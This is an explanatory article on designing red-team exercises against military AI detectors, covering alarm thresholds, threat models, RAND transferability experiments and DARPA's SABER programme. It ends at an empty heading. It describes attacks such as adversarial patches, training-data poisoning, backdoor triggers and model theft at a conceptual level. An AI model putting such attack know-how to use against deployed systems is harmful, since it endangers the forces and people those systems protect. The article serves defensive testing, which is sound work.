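# Red-teaming military AI detectors: test design, independence and funding for outside teams

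## What military AI detectors are and what a red team does

A military AI detector is a machine-learning system that armed forces use to find something in incoming data, such as a vehicle in drone video, a ship in a radar image, a faked voice in a recording or a hidden flaw in another AI model. A red team is a group with permission to act as the adversary against such a system. Its members try to make the detector miss a real target or raise a false alarm, and they report what they learn to the blue team, the people who build, operate or defend the system. The system under test usually extends beyond the software. It may include the sensors, the data links and the analyst at the screen, and a weakness in any of them can cause a missed target.

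The most familiar detectors find physical objects. Developers train them on large sets of images in which people have marked the targets. The images may come from ordinary cameras, infrared sensors, radar or sonar. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began as an attempt to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the US Air Force requested, describes MAGE, an Air Combat Command programme that automates object detection in imagery for intelligence analysts. MAGE was still in development and evaluation when the study appeared.

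A second type of detector flags synthetic media, meaning video, images or speech that a machine has generated or altered. In late 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave the company Hive a contract for such software.

The third family of detectors looks for tampering in other AI models. An adversary who can slip material into a model's training data may plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input and then makes the error the adversary wants. Some tamper detectors inspect a finished model before anyone uses it. Others monitor it while it runs, and the National Academies committee recommended this kind for the Air Force. Public examples of fielded military use are harder to find for this family. The closest is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that has paid teams to build software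 for judging whether a model has a backdoor.

### From score to alarm

A detector produces scores, and the system raises an alarm whenever a score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. An object detector draws a box around part of an image, attaches a label such as "truck" and gives the box and label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A media detector typically gives one score to a whole clip, and a tamper detector may give one to a whole model.

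The scores of real targets overlap with those of harmless objects. A truck under netting may score 0.4, and so may the roof of a shed. The miss rate is the share of real targets that score below the threshold *t*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that score *t* or more. When an operator lowers *t*, the detector misses fewer targets but flags more harmless objects. Moving the threshold can never reduce both errors. That requires a better detector, whose scores for the two groups overlap less.

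Suppose 100 trucks appear in a day's video. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector reports 70 objects, of which 60 are trucks. With the threshold at 0.3, it reports 300 objects, of which 90 are trucks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses from 40 to 10 but raises false alarms from 10 to 210.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. In this example it is 86 percent at the higher threshold and 30 percent at the lower. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports, which is 60 percent at the higher threshold and 90 percent at the lower. Research papers often report mean average precision as their headline figure. To calculate it, researchers plot precision against recall for each class of object as the threshold moves from high to low, measure the area under each curve, and average those areas over the classes.

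Mean average precision is a sensible way to compare two detectors because it does not depend on a chosen threshold. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to performance in the field, where a unit runs the detector at one threshold. The right threshold depends on the job. The National Academies committee observed that a system for fixing and attacking targets may need high precision at the expense of recall, while high recall may better serve a surveillance mission. It wanted developers to settle this trade-off during early testing instead of tuning to "some imagined optimal point".

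The choice is harder when targets are rare. Suppose a detector scans a million patches of ground that contain 100 targets. If it finds 90 of them and raises a false alarm on only one harmless patch in a thousand, the analyst still gets about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in twelve is real. A few more decoys may then be enough to make analysts stop checking the alarms, even if the adversary hides nothing.

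The threshold also determines whether an attack counts as a success, so a claim that an attack works means little unless the threshold is known. If camouflage lowers a truck's score from 0.85 to 0.5, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 will miss the truck, but one with a threshold of 0.3 will still detect it.

### Sampling expected conditions and searching for the worst

Most testing of detectors is not adversarial. In acceptance testing, the buyer checks a product against its stated requirements under the conditions the buyer expects. The Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) described a typical arrangement for a logistics project, in which it bought software that ran vendors' models on representative data, measured their accuracy and used the results to recommend which models to field. A benchmark is more standardised. It uses a fixed set of data and an agreed score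 so that many systems can be ranked on the same task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to make benchmarks a formal part of its testing, with tasks drawn from defence missions.

Both methods estimate average performance over a sample, which is what a buyer needs to know about weather, dust or an unfamiliar landscape. But an enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which a detector fails. Suppose a detector fails in one scene out of every 10,000. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes will miss the fault about nine times in ten, and the detector will pass. An adversary who discovers what those rare scenes have in common can reproduce it on all his vehicles, so that the detector usually fails to recognize them.

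A red team therefore looks for the conditions under which the detector does worst, within the limits of what a plausible enemy could know and do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output and partly because the models are opaque. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of internal parameters, most of which have no plain meaning that an engineer could check.

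Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming, because penetration testers are also authorised attackers, who look for a way into a network or a piece of software. But a printed pattern on a tarpaulin can fool an image detector without anyone touching the network, and a penetration test confined to the network would never find that weakness. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, class penetration testing among the narrow technical methods that a red team may use but should not rely on alone. However, the National Academies committee judged that the most likely attacks on military AI begin with ordinary cyber access to the data, the model or its output, so a team that can make patterns that fool the detector but has no network skills may overlook the easier route.

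Red-team results can't be used to estimate how often a detector will fail in service, because the team deliberately looks for failures. Nor does a clean report prove that the detector is safe. For example, the National Academies committee said that trying every possible backdoor trigger is intractable. An acceptance test gives a fair estimate of average performance but shows almost nothing about how the detector would perform against a determined opponent.

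In practice, red-teaming and ordinary testing overlap. Majumdar and colleagues liken red-teaming to acceptance testing in software development, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among the methods of ordinary developmental testing. The most useful arrangement is probably the one the National Academies committee proposed, in which a red team discovers an attack and the regular testers then repeat it as a routine check. This keeps a known weakness from returning, but finding new weaknesses requires a new search.

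### From war games to AI systems

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would.

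Red teams began testing machine learning much later. Researchers had known since about 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, but the Pentagon was slow to organise a response. In July 2021 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that JAIC had formed a machine-learning red team, the Test and Evaluation Group, to probe ready-made models for weaknesses before other parts of the department used them. The same year Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer who had studied attacks on machine learning at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was still calling for one central AI red team for the whole department. She cited a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, that decision makers were giving the threat too low a priority.

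By 2023 a National Academies committee had found that the Air Force tested its AI by ad hoc methods and had no formal guidance to follow. The National Academies summary recommends "an activity focused on robust artificial intelligence–based systems red-teaming", with tests against the threats this activity uncovers and investment to match. Many published attacks assume unimpeded access to the model, and the committee considered these unlikely to be practical against a deployed system with normal protections. It noted, however, that an attack developed on an accessible model sometimes transfers to one the attacker has never seen. It also found the benchmark datasets in this research inadequate for simulating operational attacks, so the published results, whether alarming or reassuring, cannot safely be assumed to hold in the field.

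The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 2024, supplied some of the missing guidance. It sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under realistic field conditions with typical users. *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme in January 2025 to build an operational AI red team. According to the agency's own page, *SABER*, the programme was needed because researchers had typically tried their attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". Until someone tries an attack in the field, it is unclear whether it would work there.

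### A branch of cyber red-teaming, or something wider

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, the established practice of staging realistic attacks on an organisation's computer systems. Most of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its Software Engineering Institute, and the Department of Defense funded their work.

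Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a cyber exercise, such as agreeing the scope with the host and scanning the system for weak points, or an attack on the conventional software around the model. On this evidence, each profession tests only half of the system, while a real attacker would target whichever half is weaker. Sinha and colleagues would therefore give cyber teams more AI expertise, and have AI teams adopt cyber teams' written rules of engagement, profiles of particular adversaries and procedures for disclosing flaws.

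Sinha and colleagues consider the objection that AI may differ in kind from other software, so that habits formed on networks would impose the wrong structure on a young field. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, whereas a decade of research has made little progress against images altered to fool classifiers. They answer that cyber teams already use layers of defence to manage flaws nobody can fully patch, such as the Spectre weaknesses in computer processors. This is a good answer about institutions but a weaker one about skill, because a team needs people who know radar to work out what makes a ship vanish from a radar image, and experience with unpatchable processors will not help with that.

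Majumdar and colleagues start from the older, military sense of red-teaming as organised doubt about a plan. They argue that testing a product that already exists comes too late. They want a red team to question an AI system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the data stage, whether an adversary could have planted samples in the training set. The team would include lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers.

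Both papers criticize current red teams for testing the model and neglecting the system around it. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, though they warn that its methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. The papers differ on what a red team should attack. Sinha and colleagues focus on a system that an enemy could attack, while Majumdar and colleagues also include the decisions that produced the system.

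Neither side has the evidence to settle this. A count of published papers measures what people write about, and military teams publish little. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but do not test it, and their examples come mainly from generative AI. Neither paper shows that one kind of team finds more faults than the other in the same detector.

In its documents, the Pentagon leans towards treating AI red-teaming as part of cyber testing. In a briefing on the Pentagon's guidance for cyber testing, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, listed a planned appendix on AI-enabled systems. Existing cyber teams may not yet be able to do the work, though. AFCEA, an association for military communications, quotes an Army colonel saying that the Army still has to develop new red-team capabilities for AI.

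The cyber model of red teaming seems the better starting point for a fielded object detector, because it requires the team to act like a particular enemy and try the easy routes first. Backdoors are the strongest case for the wider view. If testers cannot search all possible triggers in a finished model, they need to look for poisoned data before training, so a red team that starts with the finished model is too late.

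## Choosing the adversary to imitate

A red team cannot imitate every enemy, so someone has to choose one and describe it in writing. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge of the detector, physical access, money and time. Without it, nobody can interpret the result of an exercise. Hiding nine trucks out of ten reveals a more serious weakness if the red team had a can of paint and an afternoon than if it had a copy of the model and six months.

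*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the contest between attacker and model as a game whose rules researchers must state. These cover the attacker's goal and knowledge, the inputs he is allowed to produce, and who moves first. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report for the Pentagon, adds cost. It recommends that the Pentagon first ask whether an enemy wants to interfere with a given system, then what he could plausibly do, what that would cost him, and what the countermeasures would cost the defender.

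### What the adversary wants

An enemy who knows that a detector is in use can try to hide his vehicles or overwhelm the analysts with decoys. Zhang and colleagues noted that decoys carry a risk for him, because each one an analyst examines gives the defender an example for retraining the detector. A hidden vehicle that the detector misses provides no such example. The RAND team studied only hiding, partly for lack of time, so its fairly reassuring conclusions do not apply to decoys.

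The red team's goal should be no harder than what the enemy needs to achieve. Forcing a model to give one particular wrong label is much harder than forcing any error at all. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that its improved method for forcing a chosen label succeeded only about 1 to 8 percent of the time against transformers, a common type of image model, that the researchers had not used to build the attack. If an exercise requires the red team to make a tank register as an ambulance, the team will probably fail and the detector will look safe, even though an enemy who only wants the tank to go unreported has an easier job.

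### What the adversary can reach

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) contains a diagram of a battlefield AI system with eight places where an enemy could interfere. Bastian manages the SABER programme at DARPA.

Some of these attacks take place before the detector enters service. An enemy can stage scenes for the sensors to record, which puts misleading examples in the training data. He can also break into the database and poison the data, or alter the model. Tampering with a sensor or its data link can do harm both during training and in the field. Once the detector is running, the enemy can degrade the model's data feed, or place an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger in the scene. The eighth attack is to probe the system for information about the model or its training data, which causes no error by itself but makes the other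 attacks easier.

These attacks require very different resources. To use a patch, the enemy needs a printer and access to his own truck, while poisoning a database takes a break-in or an insider. Whoever writes the threat model should go through all eight attacks, strike out those the chosen enemy cannot carry out, and decide which kinds of damage count. Bastian allows cyber attacks and electronic warfare, including jamming, if they make the AI fail. Under that rule, interference that spoils the image so that the detector misses a truck would count, but jamming that only cuts the drone's control link would not.

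Experts disagree about the most likely route of attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND assumed a physical attacker, because altering the data digitally requires breaking into the network first, and an enemy inside the network could launch more destructive attacks. The National Academies committee expected most attacks to begin with ordinary cyber access. RAND's argument is a reasonable basis for limiting a study, but it doesn't show that enemies will avoid the network. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may well prefer making a detector miss things to causing an outage that would reveal the intrusion.

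A team can also work backwards from the harm. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a test of one way to do this at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In STPA-Sec, a method drawn from systems theory, analysts first list the losses they care about, then the hazards that could lead to those losses, and then the unsafe control actions that could create each hazard, such as a drone failing to raise an alarm when an intruder is present. Finally, they look for attacks that would cause those actions. Blue teams can use the method to choose defences, and Walsh and colleagues also gave it to the red team in a wargame about a drone swarm guarding a base's perimeter.

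The red team had only black-box knowledge. It worked out what jobs any such swarm must do, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it sees, and the blue team's design turned out to include every job on the list. The red team then proposed 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the blue team had a tagging system to identify its own forces. The red team succeeded in luring the drone off its route by creating ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere. That attack required no knowledge of the vision model's internals, and a red team that concentrated on the model might never have thought of it.

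The two teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team put sensitive information first. A system's owner is therefore a poor choice to write the enemy's priorities alone. The counts of successful attacks deserve less weight, since they come from a single wargame. Without a practical test, for example, the players could not settle whether adversarial patches would work.

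### What the adversary knows

A white-box attacker has the model and all its internal values, while a black-box attacker has neither. Some researchers, including Gilmer and colleagues, let a black-box attacker submit inputs and see how the model labels them. A military enemy can rarely do this, so a threat model should specify how many queries the attacker can make, if any.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that most real enemies have partial knowledge, and they ran an experiment to measure how much each piece of it helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then simulated five attackers. The best informed used the network itself to work out how to alter the pictures. Each of the others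 had to train a substitute network, alter pictures until they fooled it, and hope that the same pictures would fool the original. An attack is said to transfer when the pictures fool both networks.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
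| The design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. A classifier that is right 18 percent of the time is nearly useless, since guessing at random among ten labels would be right about 10 percent of the time. On these figures, secrecy is a weak defence, though it does make the enemy's work harder, because he has to collect and label his own data. Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to protect the model's internal values and its training data first, while weighing the cost of doing so. But their results give little reason to guard the data more closely than the design, since attackers with only the data and attackers with only the design did almost equally well.

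The RAND team also tried keeping spare models to replace one the enemy had stolen. To make the spares different, the researchers split the training data three ways, which left each model weaker. Under black-box attack, these models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

This experiment is several years old, and its toy dataset probably understates the value of secrecy. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure 32 by 32 pixels and show one object each, are so alike that an attacker who gathers his own ends up with a near copy of the defender's model. The attackers could also change every pixel digitally, which is impossible with paint. When the researchers blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the defender's accuracy under attack rose only from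 18 to 20 percent, but an army with years of private infrared footage might gain much more. The RAND team urged the Pentagon to repeat the study on models in production.

How much protection a red team finds in hiding a model's design depends heavily on the attack it tries. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred methods for making attacks transfer between models and tests them by category under common conditions. One simple method succeeded 99.6 percent of the time against the network used to build the attack, but only 7.5 percent of the time against a vision transformer. A red team that tried only this method would conclude that hiding the model's design gives excellent protection. Two more advanced methods succeeded against the same transformer 68 and 91 percent of the time.

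Wang and colleagues also found that several later methods performed worse than earlier ones. The later methods' inventors had apparently not compared them with the earlier ones. A red team should therefore choose its attacks from a common benchmark rather than take the latest published method.

These were digital changes to still pictures, and the models only had to label each picture, not find objects in it. Transfer may be harder against a detector in the field. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches developed on low-resolution pictures usually work poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. If that holds for military imagery, an army may gain more by hiding what its sensors record than by hiding which model it uses.

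### Setting access, time and money

A white-box test, which gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, shows how badly the detector could fail. Woo and Lee (2026) used one for this reason in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, and RAND did the same in its drone trials. If a skilled team with full access to the model cannot hide a truck with a certain kind of attack, an enemy who knows less is unlikely to succeed with it. Full access also compensates for the red team's limited time, since it may have only weeks to study a detector that an enemy may study for years.

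An attack that works with white-box access may still be beyond a particular enemy. To estimate whether that enemy could carry it out, the red team should have only what intelligence officers think the enemy has. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, describe the usual method when a team cannot get the real model, which is to train a substitute with open-source tools and public data and develop the attack on that. It makes sense to try attacks with white-box access first, then repeat only the successful ones with less access. A commander who faces one known enemy and can run only one test may prefer a black-box test.

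The white-box result is a bound only if the team attacks well. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so such a result is a sign of incomplete testing. They cite three follow-up studies that together showed 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported.

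A white-box test run only on a computer can lead a red team to choose the wrong attack for outdoor use. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, patterned strips laid around a car reduced the detector's confidence most, by about 86 percent. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better than the strips.

The red team's money and time should match the enemy's means, and the threat model should specify who moves first. If the enemy does, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, after which a software update can go out within hours. An expensive paint scheme that works for one week may not be worth the enemy's trouble. But the defender can respond only after noticing the attack, and missed detections are hard to notice.

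### Adversaries too contrived or too weak

Gilmer and colleagues examined research on defences against attackers who may make only very small changes to an input. Well over fifty papers used roughly this restriction, often citing security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. In a popular scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. But he could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Similarly, an enemy who wants to hide a truck from a military detector could park it in a barn instead of computing a pattern for its roof.

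RAND found something similar with sound when it tested a system that identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack that added computed noise reduced this to 70 percent, whereas ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. Even so, an enemy would probably try the simpler methods first, and a red team should too.

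Computed attacks still belong in some exercises. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, argued separately that security depends on factors such as whether an error is easy to find, whether the attacker can repeat it, and whether many models share it. An enemy could find it worth paying for a pattern that reliably fools several detectors and that a busy analyst would overlook.

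An artificial rule can also make the adversary too weak. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for a standard set of handwritten digits. It was built to resist small changes to each pixel. When they removed the limit on the size of the changes but altered only the background, so that a person could still read the digit, the defence failed every time. They also drew random lines across the image and, with no knowledge of the model, typically needed about six attempts to cause an error.

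The weakest adversary changes nothing and hopes the model will make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", and it occasionally works against any imperfect model. Its success rate gives the red team a baseline. If the detector already misses 10 percent of ordinary trucks, an attack that hides 12 percent has achieved very little. An adversary is also too weak if he uses only attacks that the blue team has trained against, or if he cannot try again after a failure.

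### A threat model for a drone's vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants to test a detector that searches for supply trucks in video from a small drone. Woo and Lee tested a similar detector from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, and wrote a threat model for it that covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Because theirs was a laboratory study, they didn't need to name an enemy or set its budget and deadline. The example below adds all three, with invented details.

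| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | The drone's camera, the detector at its normal threshold, the video link, and the analyst who checks each alarm |
| Adversary | A supply battalion with help from a national laboratory |
| Goal | Drive trucks along five kilometres of road without an alarm that the analyst confirms; any kind of error will do |
| Knowledge | The drone's type and usual height, plus public aerial images; no copy of the model and no queries |
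| Reach | His own trucks and the roadside; no access to the network, the training data or the drone |
| Money and time | $20,000 and six weeks of preparation, then 30 minutes to fit out each truck |
| Order of play | The adversary prepares first; the blue team may update the detector once, halfway through |
| Cheap methods to try first | Netting, tarpaulins, mud, tree cover and travel at night |
| Access for the red team | White-box on a test range, then black-box on the road |
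| Comparison | The same trucks, unaltered, on the same road |

The goal covers the whole journey because one clear view of a truck may be enough for an analyst. Decoys would need a separate threat model, with success measured by how much of the analysts' time they waste.

The entry on reach is the most likely to be wrong, because it rules out cyber attacks. The army should therefore write a second threat model for an intruder in the network and test it separately, to tell which weakness caused a failure. It could then combine the two, as Bastian plans to do in SABER, since a real enemy may use both.

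The entry on knowledge can go out of date overnight. If the enemy shoots down a drone and recovers a working copy of the detector, the black-box results no longer apply, and the army should plan on the white-box results until it can replace the model.

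## Organising and running the exercise

Once a threat model is agreed, an army can plan the exercise. The red and blue teams settle the rules, and testers measure how the detector performs when nobody attacks it. The red team then searches for weaknesses with the blue team's help, and later attacks the detector without that help. After the red team reports, the blue team repairs what it can, and the red team attacks again.

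The Pentagon runs its cyber tests in much the same order. The Department of Defense (2020) guidebook for these tests has six phases, and Bastian proposes to copy all six for AI. In his slides for SABER's prospective contractors, he says that AI testing has only sketchy versions of the first three phases and no equivalent of the last three.

| Cyber phase | Setting | Matching stage for a detector |
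|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | On paper | Agree the rules |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | On paper | Agree the rules |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | During development | Search with the blue team's help |
| 4. Adversarial developmental test | During development | Attack without its help |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Field conditions | Search again with its help |
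| 6. Adversarial assessment | Field conditions | Attack again without its help |

Measuring the detector without attack has no equivalent in a cyber exercise. Outsiders rarely get into a well-run network by accident, but a detector misses some trucks every day even when no one is attacking it, and the red team can't count those misses as successes.

The names of the phases may change. DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, announced a new manual that would replace the phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported the manual's release in March. But the two terms that DAU singled out for retirement belong to phases 3 and 4. The October 2025 handbook from the Navy's operational testers (OPTEVFOR, 2025) still included the cooperative and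 adversarial assessments of phases 5 and 6. An AI exercise can follow the same order whatever names the department chooses.

### Agreeing the rules

The rules set out what the red team may touch, when, and who can stop it. They should also fix the detector's version, its threshold and the definition of success before the first run. Otherwise the blue team could defeat the attack by lowering the threshold halfway through, causing more false alarms that nobody is counting.

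Examples help mark the boundary between attacking the AI and attacking everything else. Under the SABER solicitation from Bastian, the red team may break into a vehicle's computer to copy the model's internal values, or alter them so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

The red team also needs to know whether it must gain its own access. SABER's organisers don't plan to hand over database passwords or install backdoors on the sensors beforehand. This is realistic, but a team that spends a week failing to enter the network will learn nothing about the detector behind it. One compromise is to grant access after a day or two and record that the team did not get in unaided. The exercise can then produce separate findings about the network and the detector.

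Attacks on training data need a further rule, which is that the blue team must retrain the detector during the exercise. Otherwise, poisoned images will go unused and the attack will appear to have failed. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective contractor asked whether the blue teams would definitely train on poisoned data. The agency gave no guarantee but promised to test poisoned data pipelines.

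### Measuring the detector without attack

Testers next measure a baseline by running the system against ordinary trucks and recording its misses and false alarms at the threshold the unit will use. The same crew should operate the system for the baseline and under attack. If the manufacturer's engineers operate the drone for the baseline and ordinary soldiers operate it under attack, some of the lost performance may come from the change of crew. The Pentagon's office for operational testing expects cyber tests to include representative users and the people who support them, including help desk staff (DOT&E, 2018).

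SABER needs a second kind of baseline because it is also testing the red team. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's organisers will set baselines for both sides. The blue baseline is how well the vehicle performs when it is not under attack. The red baseline is how much damage the red team can do with existing tools, before the contractors deliver new ones.

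### Searching with the blue team's help

In an earlier memo, DOT&E (2014) called the cooperative phase of a cyber test an "overt" examination. Testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff and run automated scans to find every significant weakness. For a truck detector, the blue team would hand over the model, a description of its training images and a record of its past mistakes, and the analysts could explain which alarms they usually dismiss. DOT&E allowed this phase to substitute for an enemy's reconnaissance when necessary.

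This help creates a problem for any later black-box test. Engineers who have studied the model can't forget what they saw, and they may build attacks that an enemy who has never had a copy could not. In the truck example, the army planned a white-box test on a range and then a black-box test on the road. To keep the second test realistic, it could divide the red team so that one group works with the model and the other builds its own attacks from public images, knowing only which general kind of attack had worked. If the army can afford only one group, that group should do the black-box test first, even though it will waste some time on attacks that a look at the model would have ruled out.

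### Attacking without help

The adversarial phase measures damage to the mission. In a briefing for NDIA, a US defence industry association, the presenter said phase 6 is meant to characterise how attacks like those a real enemy would make affect critical missions. For the trucks, this means testing whether they can complete their five kilometres without an alarm that the analyst confirms. A pattern that lowers the detector's score in every frame still fails if the analyst spots the trucks.

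The blue team should defend itself as it normally would, and the red team should get no hints. In SABER, DARPA will let the red team learn from its own runs but allow no back-and-forth with the blue team. The agency also plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are. Stealth is important when a person watches the video, since an analyst may well report a garish tarpaulin moving along a road even if the detector ignores it.

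### Reporting, repairing and retesting

A useful report lets someone else repeat each attack. It records the detector's version and threshold, the red team's access, and every attempt, including the failures. It should also list the attacks that the team didn't try. Without this list, a commander may assume that the detector resisted jamming when the test range's rules prohibited jamming.

The blue team can then retrain the model, add a second sensor or change what the analyst does. Whichever it chooses, the testers should repeat the baseline test as well as the attack. Suppose retraining cuts the detector's misses from 12 of 20 covered trucks to 3, but increases its false alarms over farmers' tarpaulins from 10 a day to 60. The repair may then have done more harm than good.

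The red team also needs a chance to attack again with full knowledge of the fix, because an enemy who noticed it would adapt. The 18 overrated defences that Gilmer and colleagues cited are a good reason to allow this.

SABER covers little of the repair stage, although DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives better security as a red team's objective. DARPA told contractors that making the blue teams' systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, although it will share what the red team learns. An army that copies SABER will therefore have to add money and time for repairs.

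### How SABER plans to do it

SABER tests the red team as much as the vehicles. Bastian hypothesises that a team with the latest attack techniques and tools can assess a battlefield AI system more effectively than a team without them. If he is right, he hopes the team will become a model for permanent red teams.

The programme is due to last 24 months. It begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine on a drone with rotors, and two to write up the results. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments lasting about a week each, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the red team uses existing methods. The later experiments introduce the new tools, and the team revises its tactics between experiments.

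DARPA divides the work among several groups. Some contractors develop attacks, and another combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may draw on national laboratories and research centres, carries out the attacks with the contractors' support. The blue teams are existing research contractors who lend their systems and help with the experiments. Because DARPA assembles the full red team itself, a firm that knows only printing or only network intrusion can take part.

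The attacks may be physical, digital, cyber or electronic, and Bastian wants the team to chain them together. For example, it might use a network intrusion to copy a model and then use the copy to design a better adversarial patch. The patch would still have to work in glare, in bad weather and from changing angles. The ground vehicle will probably also carry ordinary and thermal cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a pattern that fools the camera may not affect the other sensors.

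DARPA plans to vary the red team's knowledge across white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box apparently means less access than black-box, though the agency's answer doesn't define it. Comparing these levels on a real vehicle would be valuable, since the RAND experiment on the value of secrecy used only tiny images.

SABER tests the perception of autonomous vehicles, which includes detection but is much wider. A ground vehicle also has to work out where it is and which terrain it can cross. In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed, and in the second it tries to make the drone fail its missions. Neither measure is a miss rate, because a vehicle may slow down after seeing an obstacle that isn't there, or after losing its position, which involves no detection error.

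The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. One prospective contractor assumed this in a question, and the agency did not correct him. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a trial at Fort Knox in which four RACER vehicles looked for simulated enemies and detected them autonomously, while a person had to approve any shot. An attack that hid those enemies without slowing the vehicles would barely affect SABER's main measure. Someone testing a target detector can organise the exercise as SABER does but will need a different measure of success.

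The plan also won't prove that the new tools caused any improvement in month 9, because by then the red team will have had eight months to get to know the vehicle. A second team that had trained for just as long with only the old tools would provide a fair comparison, but it would be expensive. The vehicle may change too, because each exercise includes a pipeline for retraining its models. Repeating some of the month 1 attacks in month 9 would at least show whether the vehicle had become easier or harder to fool.

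SABER started later than planned. DARPA told contractors to expect a start in early November 2025, but according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin won their contracts in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company working on physical attacks and field tests, announced a two-year contract in May, which suggests the work will continue into 2028. As of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

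### Controls that make the results believable

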